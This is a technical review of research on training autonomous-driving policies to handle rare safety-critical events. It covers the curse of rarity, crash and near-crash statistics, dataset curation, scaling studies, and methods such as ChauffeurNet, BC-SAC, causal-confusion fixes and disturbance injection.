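In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) show how a developer can guarantee that a policy is safe without knowing anyone's goal. They treat a constraint as a limit on an average, such as the average time a car spends too close to others. If two drivers both respect the limit, then tossing a coin before each trip to decide which one to copy also respects it. More generally, a policy is safe if its averages on all the relevant measurements match those of some such mixture of the demonstrators. Averaging the drivers' actions can still be unsafe, because if one driver swerves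 left around an obstacle and the other swerves right, the average is to drive straight at it.

They also prove that the guarantee can't go any further. For any policy outside the range of mixtures, some combination of goals and constraints makes every demonstrator's behaviour optimal and the policy unsafe. If the average gap is the only measurement and every driver averages two seconds, the range contains only two seconds. The guarantee then doesn't cover 1.9 seconds, and it covers 2.1 only if the developer adds the assumption that more room is safer.

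In a simulated junction, Lindner and colleagues' method learned constraints from left and right turns and then drove straight across without breaking them. Policies based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. However, the researchers had helped their method considerably by supplying the list of relevant measurements, including whether the car had crashed or left the road. When the method found no acceptable policy, it defaulted to keeping the car still before the junction.

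In these models, it is easier to show that behaviour is safe than that it is dangerous. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that an expert can always show that a safe state is safe by passing through it. But driving at a given following distance doesn't show that the distance is safe, because the danger depends on what the driver in front does. Someone can follow at half a second for years without a crash if the car in front never brakes hard. Recordings of closer gaps would therefore show whether those gaps are safe only if they also included hard braking.

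### The curse of rarity

Even when a fleet has recorded some hard braking, a network may learn very slowly from it. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the *curse of rarity* and state it as a theorem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

At each training step, every example pushes a given network setting up or down by some amount Y, and the *gradient* for that setting is the average push over all possible examples. Training has to estimate it from a batch of n examples. Let p be the share of examples that are safety-critical. The theorem compares two estimates:

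- The ordinary estimate adds up Y for all n examples and divides by n.
- The rare-only estimate counts Y as zero for every normal example, then also divides by n.

Liu and Feng make two assumptions. The first is *cancellation*: pushes from normal examples average out to zero, so both estimates have the same average, μ. The second is *equal size*: the average of Y², written E[Y²], is the same among rare examples as among all examples. For a single example, the variances are then

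ordinary: E[Y²] − μ²

rare-only: p·E[Y²] − μ², which is at most p·(E[Y²] − μ²)

The variance from ordinary examples is therefore at least 1/p times the variance from safety-critical examples alone, where p is the fraction of examples that are safety-critical. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the factor is at least a million.

Suppose a batch has 100 million examples, of which 100 are safety-critical, and those 100 all have the same gradient. An estimate of the overall gradient that uses only the safety-critical examples is typically off by about 10%. The ordinary estimate, which uses every example, typically has an error about 100 times as large as the gradient itself.

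Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with their measure of rarity, r = −log₁₀ p, which is 3 for one in a thousand and 6 for one in a million. The factor 1/p equals 10ʳ, but it is inversely proportional to p, so halving p only doubles it. The ordinary variance itself does not have to grow. In the example, making emergencies ten times rarer would leave the noise in the ordinary estimate almost unchanged, but the signal would still be harder to find because the gradient would shrink to a tenth.

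The cancellation assumption suits a task that Liu and Feng had worked on before, in which simulated traffic learns to provoke a car under test and learns almost nothing from uneventful moments. It does not suit a policy that is learning to drive, because the policy learns to stay in its lane from normal examples. Liu and Feng reply that the assumption keeps the analysis clean and is "not strictly required in practice". They argue that normal examples need only contribute far less to the gradient than rare ones. However, this compares total contributions, and the rare total shrinks with p. If p is one in a million, the average normal example has to contribute far less than a millionth of what the average rare one does. Otherwise the rare-only estimate points in the wrong direction, and a policy trained on it alone could get worse at ordinary driving.

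The theorem requires normal examples to have large individual values of Y that cancel out. If Y were exactly zero for every normal example, the two estimates would be identical and the factor would be 1. Liu and Feng expect the equal-size assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the settings are random, but that is when a driving policy still has most to learn from normal examples. Later, Y may be smaller in size for normal examples than for emergencies. If the average of Y² is 100 times larger among rare examples than overall, the curse remains, but the guaranteed factor drops from a million in the idealised case to 10,000.

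Giving rare examples extra weight can make up for a small p if developers choose the examples well. Liu and Feng (2022) warn in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the article, that the selection must include near misses in which the car responded well, as well as crashes, so that training can reward good responses and penalise bad ones. When p is zero, weighting cannot help because the rare-only estimate is zero in every batch.

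Liu and Feng propose three remedies: collecting or generating more data on rare events and using it better, building models that generalise and reason well enough to need less of that data, and making safety-critical events less frequent, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors. Their own technique, dense reinforcement learning, is an example of using rare data better. Making the events less frequent reduces the danger directly, but it also leaves fewer examples, so each further improvement becomes harder to learn from experience.

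## How much danger driving records contain, and whether more records help

The curse of rarity gets worse as p, the share of safety-critical examples, shrinks. Crash statistics and recordings of everyday trips show roughly how small p is.

### Miles and hours between events

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that vehicles in the United States covered 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and had 6.18 million police-reported crashes, or one per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, any of which might be the one recording. The National Safety Council lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, so the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles. Adding the council's estimate of unreported crashes roughly doubles the number of vehicles, to 23.3 million.

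Official statistics don't cover near misses, so researchers count them in *naturalistic driving studies*, which record volunteers' everyday trips. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, a team at Virginia Tech fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars around Washington, DC, in 2003 and 2004. Over about 2 million miles and 43,000 hours of driving, the team found 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to manoeuvre rapidly to avoid a collision. Many of the volunteers were young or drove a lot, so the average driver may have fewer near-crashes per mile.

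The table below gives both rates in hours. The near-crash figure uses the study's own hours. The others assume 31 mph, the average speed in a large set of recordings from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used those recordings to train driving policies.

| Event, for one vehicle | Miles per event | Hours of driving per event |
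|---|---|---|
| Near-crash | 2,600 | 57 |
| Any crash, including unreported ones | 141,000 | 4,600 |
| Police-reported crash | 301,000 | 9,700 |
| Crash that injures or kills someone | 1.05 million | 34,000 |
| Fatal crash | 59 million | 1.9 million |

If each event lasts five seconds, about one five-second example in 41,000 shows a near-crash and about one in 7 million shows a police-reported crash. At these rates, NVIDIA's 8,192 hours would contain around 145 near-crashes and probably no more than one police-reported crash. The true numbers are probably lower, because developers' own drivers are usually trained for the job. The worst events are also becoming rarer. NHTSA (2026) estimates that US road deaths fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025.

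### Waymo's search for rare scenes

A company with millions of recorded miles can search them for unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset. Waymo's software had already labelled the road users, lanes and movements in its logs. Automatic filters then searched the logs using rules based on those labels and a multimodal language model. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the filters kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of these, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or about 0.03% of the total.

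The published dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, in eleven categories:

- **Construction:** road closures, workers directing traffic, damaged surfaces.
- **Intersections:** turns across heavy traffic or with a poor view, drivers breaking the rules, cable cars.
- **Pedestrians:** people who are hard to see, or who do something unexpected.
- **Cyclists:** riders in groups or losing control.
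- **Cut-ins:** vehicles that cross into the car's path.
- **Debris:** animals, boxes, broken glass, floods, roadside fires.
- **Multi-lane manoeuvres:** freeway merges, or passing a blocked vehicle.
- **Single-lane manoeuvres:** overtaking on narrow roads, or passing an open car door.
- **Special vehicles:** emergency vehicles that block the road or need the car to pull over.
- **Spotlight:** difficult scenes that people picked out, with a language model's help in searching for unusual objects.
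- **Others:** whatever fits none of these.

None of these categories requires a crash, and crashes can account for very few of the scenes. At the average American rate, 6.4 million miles would include about 21 police-reported crashes. The 2,000 miles that passed review amount to about 12,000 scenes if each lasts 20 seconds at 31 mph, so those crashes would be about 0.2% of them. Near-crashes could be more common. At the 100-Car rate they would be perhaps a fifth of the scenes, though Waymo's cars and drivers probably have fewer than the volunteers in that study did. Most of the dataset is therefore rare situations that the car or its driver handled successfully. The car goes straight in more than half of the segments, although Xu and colleagues count hard braking and emergency swerves as going straight.

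The dataset is also a weak test of hazard perception because of how Waymo chose the test moments. Reviewers marked the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible, but they had instructions to pick one where the car had already begun to respond, for instance by braking. A policy that receives the car's recent speed therefore gets a hint that something is wrong, though it may still have to choose a response.

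Unlike ordinary recordings, the dataset includes information about paths nobody drove. For each marked moment, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off two points for each serious fault, such as a near miss, a late reaction or an illegal move. At least one path had to be acceptable, but the other two could be poor or dangerous. A policy's score is the rating of the path closest to its own, minus a penalty if the two differ greatly, with a minimum score of 4. Waymo has released these ratings for only the 479 validation segments.

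### Planning without cameras

A policy can score well on uneventful recordings without seeing the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). nuScenes is a public dataset of about 1,000 short scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. They gave a small network 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned path for the next three seconds was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. The best camera-based planner in their comparison was 0.37 metres off.

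The instruction helped because the researchers derived it from where the driver went next, but without it the network's error was still only 0.35 metres.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes driving data. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 metres. UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, did worse, at 1.03 metres, when it did not receive the car's speed and other motion data directly. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to a second planner, VAD, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, it planned highly impractical paths.

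Cameras did make a difference on a measure more sensitive to mistakes, which is how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. Li and colleagues' own camera-free network crossed it 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD with the same motion data. Collisions are harder to compare because the recording cars never hit anything. Zhai and colleagues' network planned a path through another road user in 0.19% of the 4,819 test samples, and the best camera-based planner did so in 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples.

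These results come mostly from nuScenes, and they don't show that every open-loop test is worthless. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied scenes. Zhai and colleagues' network had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst in the closed-loop test, with a success rate of 1%.

Larger collections can be just as lopsided. In NVIDIA's recordings, the car keeps to its lane 91.8% of the time, turns 5.2% and changes lanes 3%. Naumann and colleagues left past positions out of their policy's inputs so that it would have to rely on the cameras. Adding two side cameras to the front one reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5%, but the average error barely changed because the average is mostly lane keeping.

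### More hours, larger networks

Several groups have measured how much extra recordings help by training the same kind of policy on larger and larger datasets. The largest such experiment on real camera recordings here is by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, who had up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Their open-loop error followed a power law:

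error = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

Here X is the number of demonstrations, and the error is the normalised average distance from the human driver's path. Doubling the data reduces the error by about 12%, so halving it takes about 40 times as much data.

Closed-loop results followed a different curve. Zheng and colleagues let the policies drive in 100 simulated scenes they had reconstructed from recordings. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first but slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. The researchers suspect that once a policy stays fairly close to the human path, getting closer makes little difference to safety in most scenes. They also acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different settings, so the two curves are hard to compare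 directly.

Naumann and colleagues trained policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of data and saw a much earlier plateau. In a simulator, their policies drove about 1 km on average before leaving the road, and this distance stopped increasing after 256 hours. The test used two highway scenarios with little traffic, so it mainly measured whether the policy could stay in its lane. The researchers partly blame compounding error.

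Their open-loop error kept falling, but each further improvement took more data. They estimated that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because the same method had predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192. A larger network reached that error with only about 3,000 hours, so part of the slowdown was due to the small network.

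A Waymo team got a more encouraging closed-loop result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours of manual driving and enlarged the network along with the data. Simulated failures kept falling as training compute grew. One possible reason for the difference is that these policies received lists of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of raw camera images. However, a drive counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A policy could therefore reduce its failures just by matching human speed more closely, so the combined count doesn't show how far collisions fell.

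How much more data helps also seems to depend on the type of planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners in the CARLA simulator. The first produced a single path, which tends to be a compromise when experts' choices vary. The second, a *diffusion* planner, learned the range of paths an expert might take and picked one. The single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner gained about as much from each doubling of the data, up to the largest dataset, and with the extra data it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind.

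But Holtz and colleagues were adding eventful driving. Each of their simulated routes contained a scenario that called for a particular skill, and the expert program showed how to handle it. The best version completed 72.7% of the test routes. Its remaining failures included running red lights and reacting too late when time was short.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside policies for signs of why such reactions come late. They trained a behaviour-cloning policy on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from real traffic, and its closed-loop results levelled off after roughly 20,000. They then used simple classifiers to extract the network's predictions of other vehicles' positions from its internal activity. With more data, the policy got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles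 that were approaching from those moving away.

Before the cloned policy's simulated collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second (ten steps). A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres in that time and needs nearly all of that distance to stop, even if it brakes hard at once. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions, but the signal also came late before those. When Jeon and colleagues edited the cloned policy's internal predictions about another vehicle, the policy's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, so late predictions are probably one cause of the crashes.

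### Choosing which records to add

Zheng and colleagues also tried changing the mix of data while keeping the total fixed. Out of 23 scene types, they picked two in which the policy did poorly and added examples in two steps, which they describe as doubling and quadrupling. The actual increases were less even:

| Scene type | Examples at the start | After the first increase | After the second increase |
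|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes for a side road | 4,972 | 7,218 (error down 9.7%) | 21,836 (error down 32.9%) |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 1,485 (error down 16.9%) | 2,569 (error down 22.8%) |

Adding about 17,000 lane changes cut the error on lane changes by a third. If that error had followed the overall power law, the same reduction would have taken about eight times as much data of every kind, or some 15 million more demonstrations. However, though uncommon, lane changes are ordinary manoeuvres, and the gains are in open-loop error. The experiment doesn't establish that extra examples of emergencies would help as much, or that the car would crash less.

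A policy can sometimes handle a type of scene that was missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and queueing to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy did worse on these than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had mostly closed, apparently because the policy could combine highway driving with the low-speed swerves it had seen elsewhere. A policy can't learn to make an emergency stop this way if its training data contains almost no hard braking.

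Developers can also automate the choice of data. The method in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings into groups, estimates how much each group would improve the policy's scores, and repeatedly adds data from the group with the largest estimated gain. It outperformed other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. The scores mostly measured compliance with driving rules, so a group of recordings ranks highly only if the tests include situations where those recordings help.

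Selection also works only if the log contains enough relevant examples. Performance on the merging scenes improved with 2,569 examples. Collecting that many near-crashes at the 100-Car rate would take about 6.8 million miles of driving, roughly the size of the log Waymo searched. Collecting that many police-reported crashes would take about 770 million miles. If one near-crash in a hundred involves a child running into the road, collecting 2,569 of those would take about 680 million miles.

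## Experiments that add collisions and recoveries to the training of driving policies

Developers can alter recordings of safe driving to include collisions, or score a policy on whether it collides, instead of waiting for a fleet to record enough emergencies.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo used altered recordings in 2018 for ChauffeurNet, a policy that Bansal and colleagues trained on about 60 days of expert driving without collisions. The network receives an overhead plan of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres instead of camera images. The plan shows the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for each road user detected by a separate system. From this, the network predicts the car's path for the next two seconds. Moving a box on a plan is much easier than faking a camera image, as Pomerleau had to do for ALVINN.

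To make a shifted trajectory, the researchers took a recorded stretch of driving and kept its start and end. At the midpoint, they moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the three points. The second half of the new path shows the car returning to its original path. They discarded paths that curved too sharply to drive, but kept those in which the car hit another vehicle or left the road. Each shifted example counted a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

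The training objective also included penalties. The collision loss measures how far the car's predicted box overlaps the boxes of other road users, and the off-road loss measures how far it overlaps anything that isn't road. If the network trained only on safe recordings, the collision loss would soon stop having any effect, because the network would predict paths close to the expert's, which never touch anything, and the overlap would be zero. Including shifted paths that hit something keeps the loss active.

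However, those paths create a conflict, because the imitation part of the objective rewards copying a path that the collision loss penalises. The researchers addressed this with *imitation dropout*, which drops the imitation part for a random half of the examples.

They built five models to find out which ingredients mattered, and ran each test in 20 simulated variations:

| Model | Training | Starting off-centre before a bend | Passing a parked car |
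|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behaviour cloning | Never recovered | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it |
| M1 | M0 plus shifted trajectories | Recovered in about half | Hit it about half the time |
| M2 | M1 plus the penalties | Recovered in about half | Hit it about half the time |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | Always recovered | Hit it about half the time |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Always recovered | Hit it 10% of the time |

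Training on shifted trajectories alone taught M1 to recover at lower speeds, but M1 and M2 both hit the parked car about as often as M0, even though M2's training also penalised collisions. The penalty made a clear difference only in M4, where no other training objective opposed it in half of the examples. M4 collided in two of the 20 test variations, while the other models collided in about ten. Smaller differences would mean little with so few variations. In some of them, the car also started so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the parked car.

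M4 did worse than M3 behind a slow vehicle, where it twice tried to overtake and scraped the edge of the road. All five models handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well, so a test of only uneventful driving would not have distinguished them.

An open-loop test would have ranked the wrong model higher, because on 10,000 recorded examples M0's predicted paths were closer to the human driver's than M4's. In an open-loop test on shifted examples, however, M1 did better than M0. An open-loop test can therefore detect a missing skill if its examples require that skill.

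Bansal and colleagues also used M4 to drive a real car, but they judged the model not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Shifting a recording changes only the self-driving car's motion, so their training still includes no examples of a child running out unexpectedly.

### Adding a penalty for coming too close

A later Waymo team let the policy drive in a simulator during training, so that it could experience its own collisions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behaviour cloning with a reinforcement learning method called soft actor-critic, or SAC. The policy in their method, BC-SAC, learns to maximise

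expected total reward + λ · average log-probability of the expert's actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. In situations that the recordings cover well, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere it depends mainly on the reward.

The reward covers only collisions and driving off the road. The collision term is zero while the car is more than a metre from the nearest vehicle, and falls steadily to −1 at contact. The off-road term is zero while the car is more than a metre inside the edge of the road, −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it. The policy has to learn everything else by imitation, including traffic rules and a comfortable driving style. The researchers chose the one-metre margins themselves.

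The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second scenes. To find the difficult scenes, the team used a classifier from *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). The classifier predicts whether Waymo's experimental planning software would crash or nearly crash if it drove a scene in simulation. A scene can therefore count as difficult even if the vehicle that recorded it had no trouble.

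Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with behaviour cloning, SAC alone and MGAIL. MGAIL is a form of imitation learning in which the policy drives during training. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's drives from the expert's, and the policy learns to drive so that the network can't tell the two apart. The table gives results for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is a scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road, and route progress is the distance the car covers as a share of the expert's.

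| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, full test set | Route progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the best imitation method. On the full test set it failed slightly more often, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less of the route, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything, so some of the improvement might come from caution. Caution is unlikely to explain all of it. When trained on all the scenes instead, BC-SAC covered 95% of the expert's distance on average, although this varied a lot between runs, and it still failed in only 3.72% of the hardest scenes, compared with 7.28% for MGAIL. In a separate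 experiment, a small reward for progress made the car cover noticeably more distance without many more failures.

The simulated traffic is a bigger problem for interpreting these numbers. Other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so if the car slowed down where the human driver hadn't, a vehicle behind would drive into it. The team examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's, another road user hit the car because it had departed from the recorded drive. Real drivers would have braked in some of those cases. But the simulator also can't produce failures that begin with another road user reacting to the car.

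In one test scene, similar to the case of the parked van, a person gets out of a double-parked car. The MGAIL policy hits them, while BC-SAC leaves enough room. The recording includes the person, so BC-SAC could be trained on such encounters in the simulator and lose reward for passing too close. If no recorded scene contained anyone stepping out, there would be no such encounters in which to penalise it.

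### Training on harder scenes

Bronstein and colleagues built their classifier to test how the choice of scenes affects a policy. They had more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million ten-second scenes. In a sample that they inspected, the recording vehicle was the only moving road user in about half of the scenes. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter. The researchers trained the same kind of policy, a mixture of MGAIL and behaviour cloning, on different selections and tested each one on 20,000 representative scenes:

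| Training scenes | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| All scenes | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A mixture that shifts towards harder scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Here a failure means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

The policy trained only on the easiest tenth of scenes kept to its route better than any other, yet it collided almost three times as often as one trained on a random tenth. This is unusually direct evidence that a policy can become good at uneventful driving without learning to avoid collisions. But the easiest tenth is much emptier than ordinary driving and consists largely of scenes such as empty one-lane roads. The comparison therefore measures what a policy gains from everyday encounters with traffic, not what it would gain from emergencies.

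Training on ten times as much driving of the usual mix made no significant difference. Favouring hard scenes reduced collisions, but in easy scenes the policy trained only on the hardest tenth did no better than the one trained on a random tenth, and did worse on some measures. Starting with an even mixture and gradually giving more weight to harder scenes produced the best overall result.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, narrowing the training data to the hardest 1% of scenes hurt behaviour cloning much more than BC-SAC. Cloning trained on the hardest 1% did worse on every test set than cloning trained on the hardest 10%. Even on the hardest 1% of test scenes, it failed in 7.66%, compared with 5.79%. Cloning trained on all the scenes did worse on those hardest test scenes, failing in 9.74%, but better on the broader test sets. The hardest 1% contained only 40,000 training scenes, a tenth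 as many as the hardest 10%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity. BC-SAC trained on the hardest 1% failed in 3.61% of the hardest test scenes. Lu and colleagues suggest that cloning needs a lot of data because it has to infer what good driving is from examples alone.

### Braking because the car is already braking

Extra recordings can also fail to help because they contain a shortcut. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and its inputs include the car's recent motion. An expert who brakes for three seconds at a stop sign provides 30 examples of braking. In 29 of them, the car was already braking a tenth of a second earlier. A policy that repeats the previous action therefore matches the expert 29 times out of 30 without using the sign. It is wrong only when braking should begin. When this policy drives by itself, no expert starts the braking,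 so it never stops at the sign.

This is the *copycat problem*, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats as a common form of *causal confusion*. A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on. If the developer covers the dashboard, the policy has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better even though it has less information.

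De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy given this number predicted the expert's moves more accurately on unseen recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove in the game, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

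Imitating an expert can also teach a policy to stay stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the CARLA simulator on up to 100 hours of driving by an expert program. In the recordings, a car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still the next moment, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped and never set off again. The researchers call this the *inertia problem*, and it caused a larger share of failures as the training data increased. Ten hours of driving gave the best results in most of their tests. All the recordings came from one small town, so the additional hours contained little variety.

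Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, the success rate rose from 13% to 24%, though some cars still failed to restart. The researchers also trained two policies that differed only in their random numbers. One crashed more often and the other tended to stop for no reason, so comparing methods using one training run of each can be misleading.

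Causal confusion is especially dangerous in an emergency. Before a child appears from behind a van, the car has been moving steadily, so a policy that relies on the car's recent motion would tend to keep going. The start of braking is a small fraction of all braking in the recordings, and the start of emergency braking is far rarer.

One way to discourage the shortcut is to hide the car's past positions during training. Bansal and colleagues did this for half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, so the model had to rely on other cues to slow down. They then ran M4 in 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles, and it responded correctly every time. All five of their models were trained this way, so the copycat problem is not an obvious explanation for M0's failures.

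De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. To choose a subset, they either let versions of the policy act and compare their scores, or ask an expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Comparing scores still requires some versions to act on misleading inputs, so for a car it should be done in a simulator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* describes a method that needs neither test runs nor an expert to question. It targets the previous action, which is already known to mislead the policy, and learns entirely from recordings.

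Another approach is to vary how the demonstrations begin. If a developer chooses the starting state at random, no earlier action by the expert can have produced it, so some misleading connections disappear. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to identify inputs that the policy should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target.

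### Crashing on purpose

A small drone can learn from real collisions because they cost almost nothing. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) put a cheap drone inside a protective hull and let it crash 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments, over about 40 hours of flying. The drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and tried again. Later flights used a partly trained policy, so the drone crashed mainly where the policy was still weak.

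The crashes also provided a way to label the camera images. An accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, and the researchers labelled images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and those just before impact as unsafe. They ignored the images in between. They then trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. To steer, the drone applied the network to the left part, the right part and the whole of its current image, and turned towards whichever side looked clearer.

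In six test environments, two of which had appeared in training, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before hitting something. A drone that steered by estimating distances from its camera image flew 3 to 26 metres. People flying with only the camera image flew 69 to 120 metres, although the trained drone did better than they did in a narrow hallway, with and without chairs. The experiment shows that a policy can learn obstacle avoidance largely from failures, but the researchers didn't train the same network on safe flights alone, so it's unclear how much the crashes added.

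A car can't learn this way on a public road, but a developer can push an expert towards danger and record how the expert gets out of it. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, do this in simulation with programs as the experts. At each step, their software works out which push on the controls would do most to bring the robot towards an obstacle, and adds a push of random size in that direction to the expert's command. The robot follows the combined command, but the training data contain only the expert's own command, so the policy never trains on the push. This solves the problem that made Pomerleau give up deliberate swerves.

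Random pushes are simpler and can produce the well-spread demonstrations that reduce compounding error, but Qiu and colleagues found that aiming the pushes at danger worked better. For a simulated walking robot, targeted pushes reduced collisions, while random ones did no better than behaviour cloning. A simulated racing car on an unfamiliar track travelled an average of 26 metres before crashing or finishing the lap with plain cloning, 43 to 49 with random pushes and 68 with targeted ones.

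They then tested policies trained in simulation on a real drone, with 12 flights for each method. The drone trained with targeted pushes completed nine flights without a collision, compared with three for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy often failed by backing away from an obstacle correctly and then continuing to fly backwards after a gap had opened, because its demonstrations included very little backward flight. The policy trained with pushes also avoided a person walking across its path, although its training obstacles were simulated cylinders. Learning to recover from its own deviations may therefore have helped the drone avoid a danger it did not create, though this was only a demonstration.

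Pushing the walking robot harder improved safety only up to a point. When the maximum push rose from 30% to 70% of the robot's control range, the collision rate fell from 37% to 19%. Too strong a push puts the robot where even the expert can't recover, so the demonstration no longer contains a useful response. The researchers did not test their method for road traffic, which would require a simulator or a closed track.

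### Unsafe paths close to the expert's

Recent work on driving has returned to using altered trajectories, now with much larger networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, start with a *world-action model*, a single network that generates both future camera images and the car's path. Like a behaviour-cloning policy, it learns to generate paths by imitating the expert's. They then train it further on examples of what not to do, and call the result NegWAM.

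The examples come from a catalogue of about 16,000 possible four-second paths, not from real crashes. For each recorded scene, software selects any paths that differ from the expert's by an average of 0.3 to 1 metre but score zero under NAVSIM's rules, for example because they hit another road user or leave the road. About 86% of the training scenes have at least one such path.

NegWAM's training uses the unsafe paths in two ways. First, it applies a repulsion penalty when the predicted path comes too close to an unsafe one. If an unsafe path is a distance a from the expert's, the penalty begins when the predicted path is within 0.9a of the unsafe path, so it is zero when the network predicts the expert's path. This avoids the conflict between copying and safety that ChauffeurNet's colliding examples created. Second, it trains the network to rank the expert's path above the unsafe ones in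 the same scene.

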